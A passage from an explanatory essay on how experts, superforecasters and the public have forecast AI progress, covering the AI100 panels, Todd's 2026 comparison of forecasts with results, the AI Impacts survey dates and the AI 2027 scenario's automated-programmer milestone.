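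Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, returned to the 2021 predictions in a talk that November and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). Ignorance of the trend can't be the whole answer, because the 2021 panel wrote that performance kept rising with more data and larger models. It still expected that robust generalisation would probably require combining symbolic and statistical reasoning. A curve of average error in predicting text doesn't show when particular abilities will appear, so the panel could accept the curve and still be surprised by what models could do. Few people could also have foreseen how much companies would spend on scaling.

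More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and Todd says his own forecasts of March 2025 did too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

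This usefully corrects the idea that AI forecasts are usually hype, but 18 months is a short period, and it was unusually good for software and mathematics. A similar exercise on driverless cars in 2021 would have supported the opposite conclusion.

### What current forecasts cover

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ partly because they describe different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public on questions including when AGI would arrive, how AI would affect society by 2040, and how METR's time horizons would grow in the near term. The first two questions cover every area at once, and the third mainly covers software.

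In 2023, AI Impacts, which also ran the 2016 survey, questioned 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question affects the answers at least as much as researchers' views of the technology do.

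*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes as its first milestone a software system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It then estimates how much that would speed up research. The scenario put this milestone in early 2027, but by the end of 2025 the group's estimates were a few years later.

The AI Futures Project's forecast and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 date could both be right, because a definition that covers every task is met only when AI can do the last of them. AI might, for example, replace programmers in 2029 but not outperform the best diplomats and sales managers until 2047. The two forecasts disagree about how long the slowest areas will take once software is automated, and neither gives a separate date for predicting behaviour or dealing with people.

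Without such forecasts, any ranking is partly guesswork. Over the next two or three years, software and mathematics will probably keep advancing fastest, and models will probably overcome the remaining visual weaknesses that developers work to fix. Forecasts of average behaviour in familiar situations will improve little, because there is little left to gain. Forecasts for individuals will depend more on what personal information people let companies have than on better models. Progress in negotiation is the hardest to predict, because nobody has years of comparable scores to extrapolate. A research group could start collecting these by having each year's best system bargain over the same goods with a new sample of 1,000 strangers.
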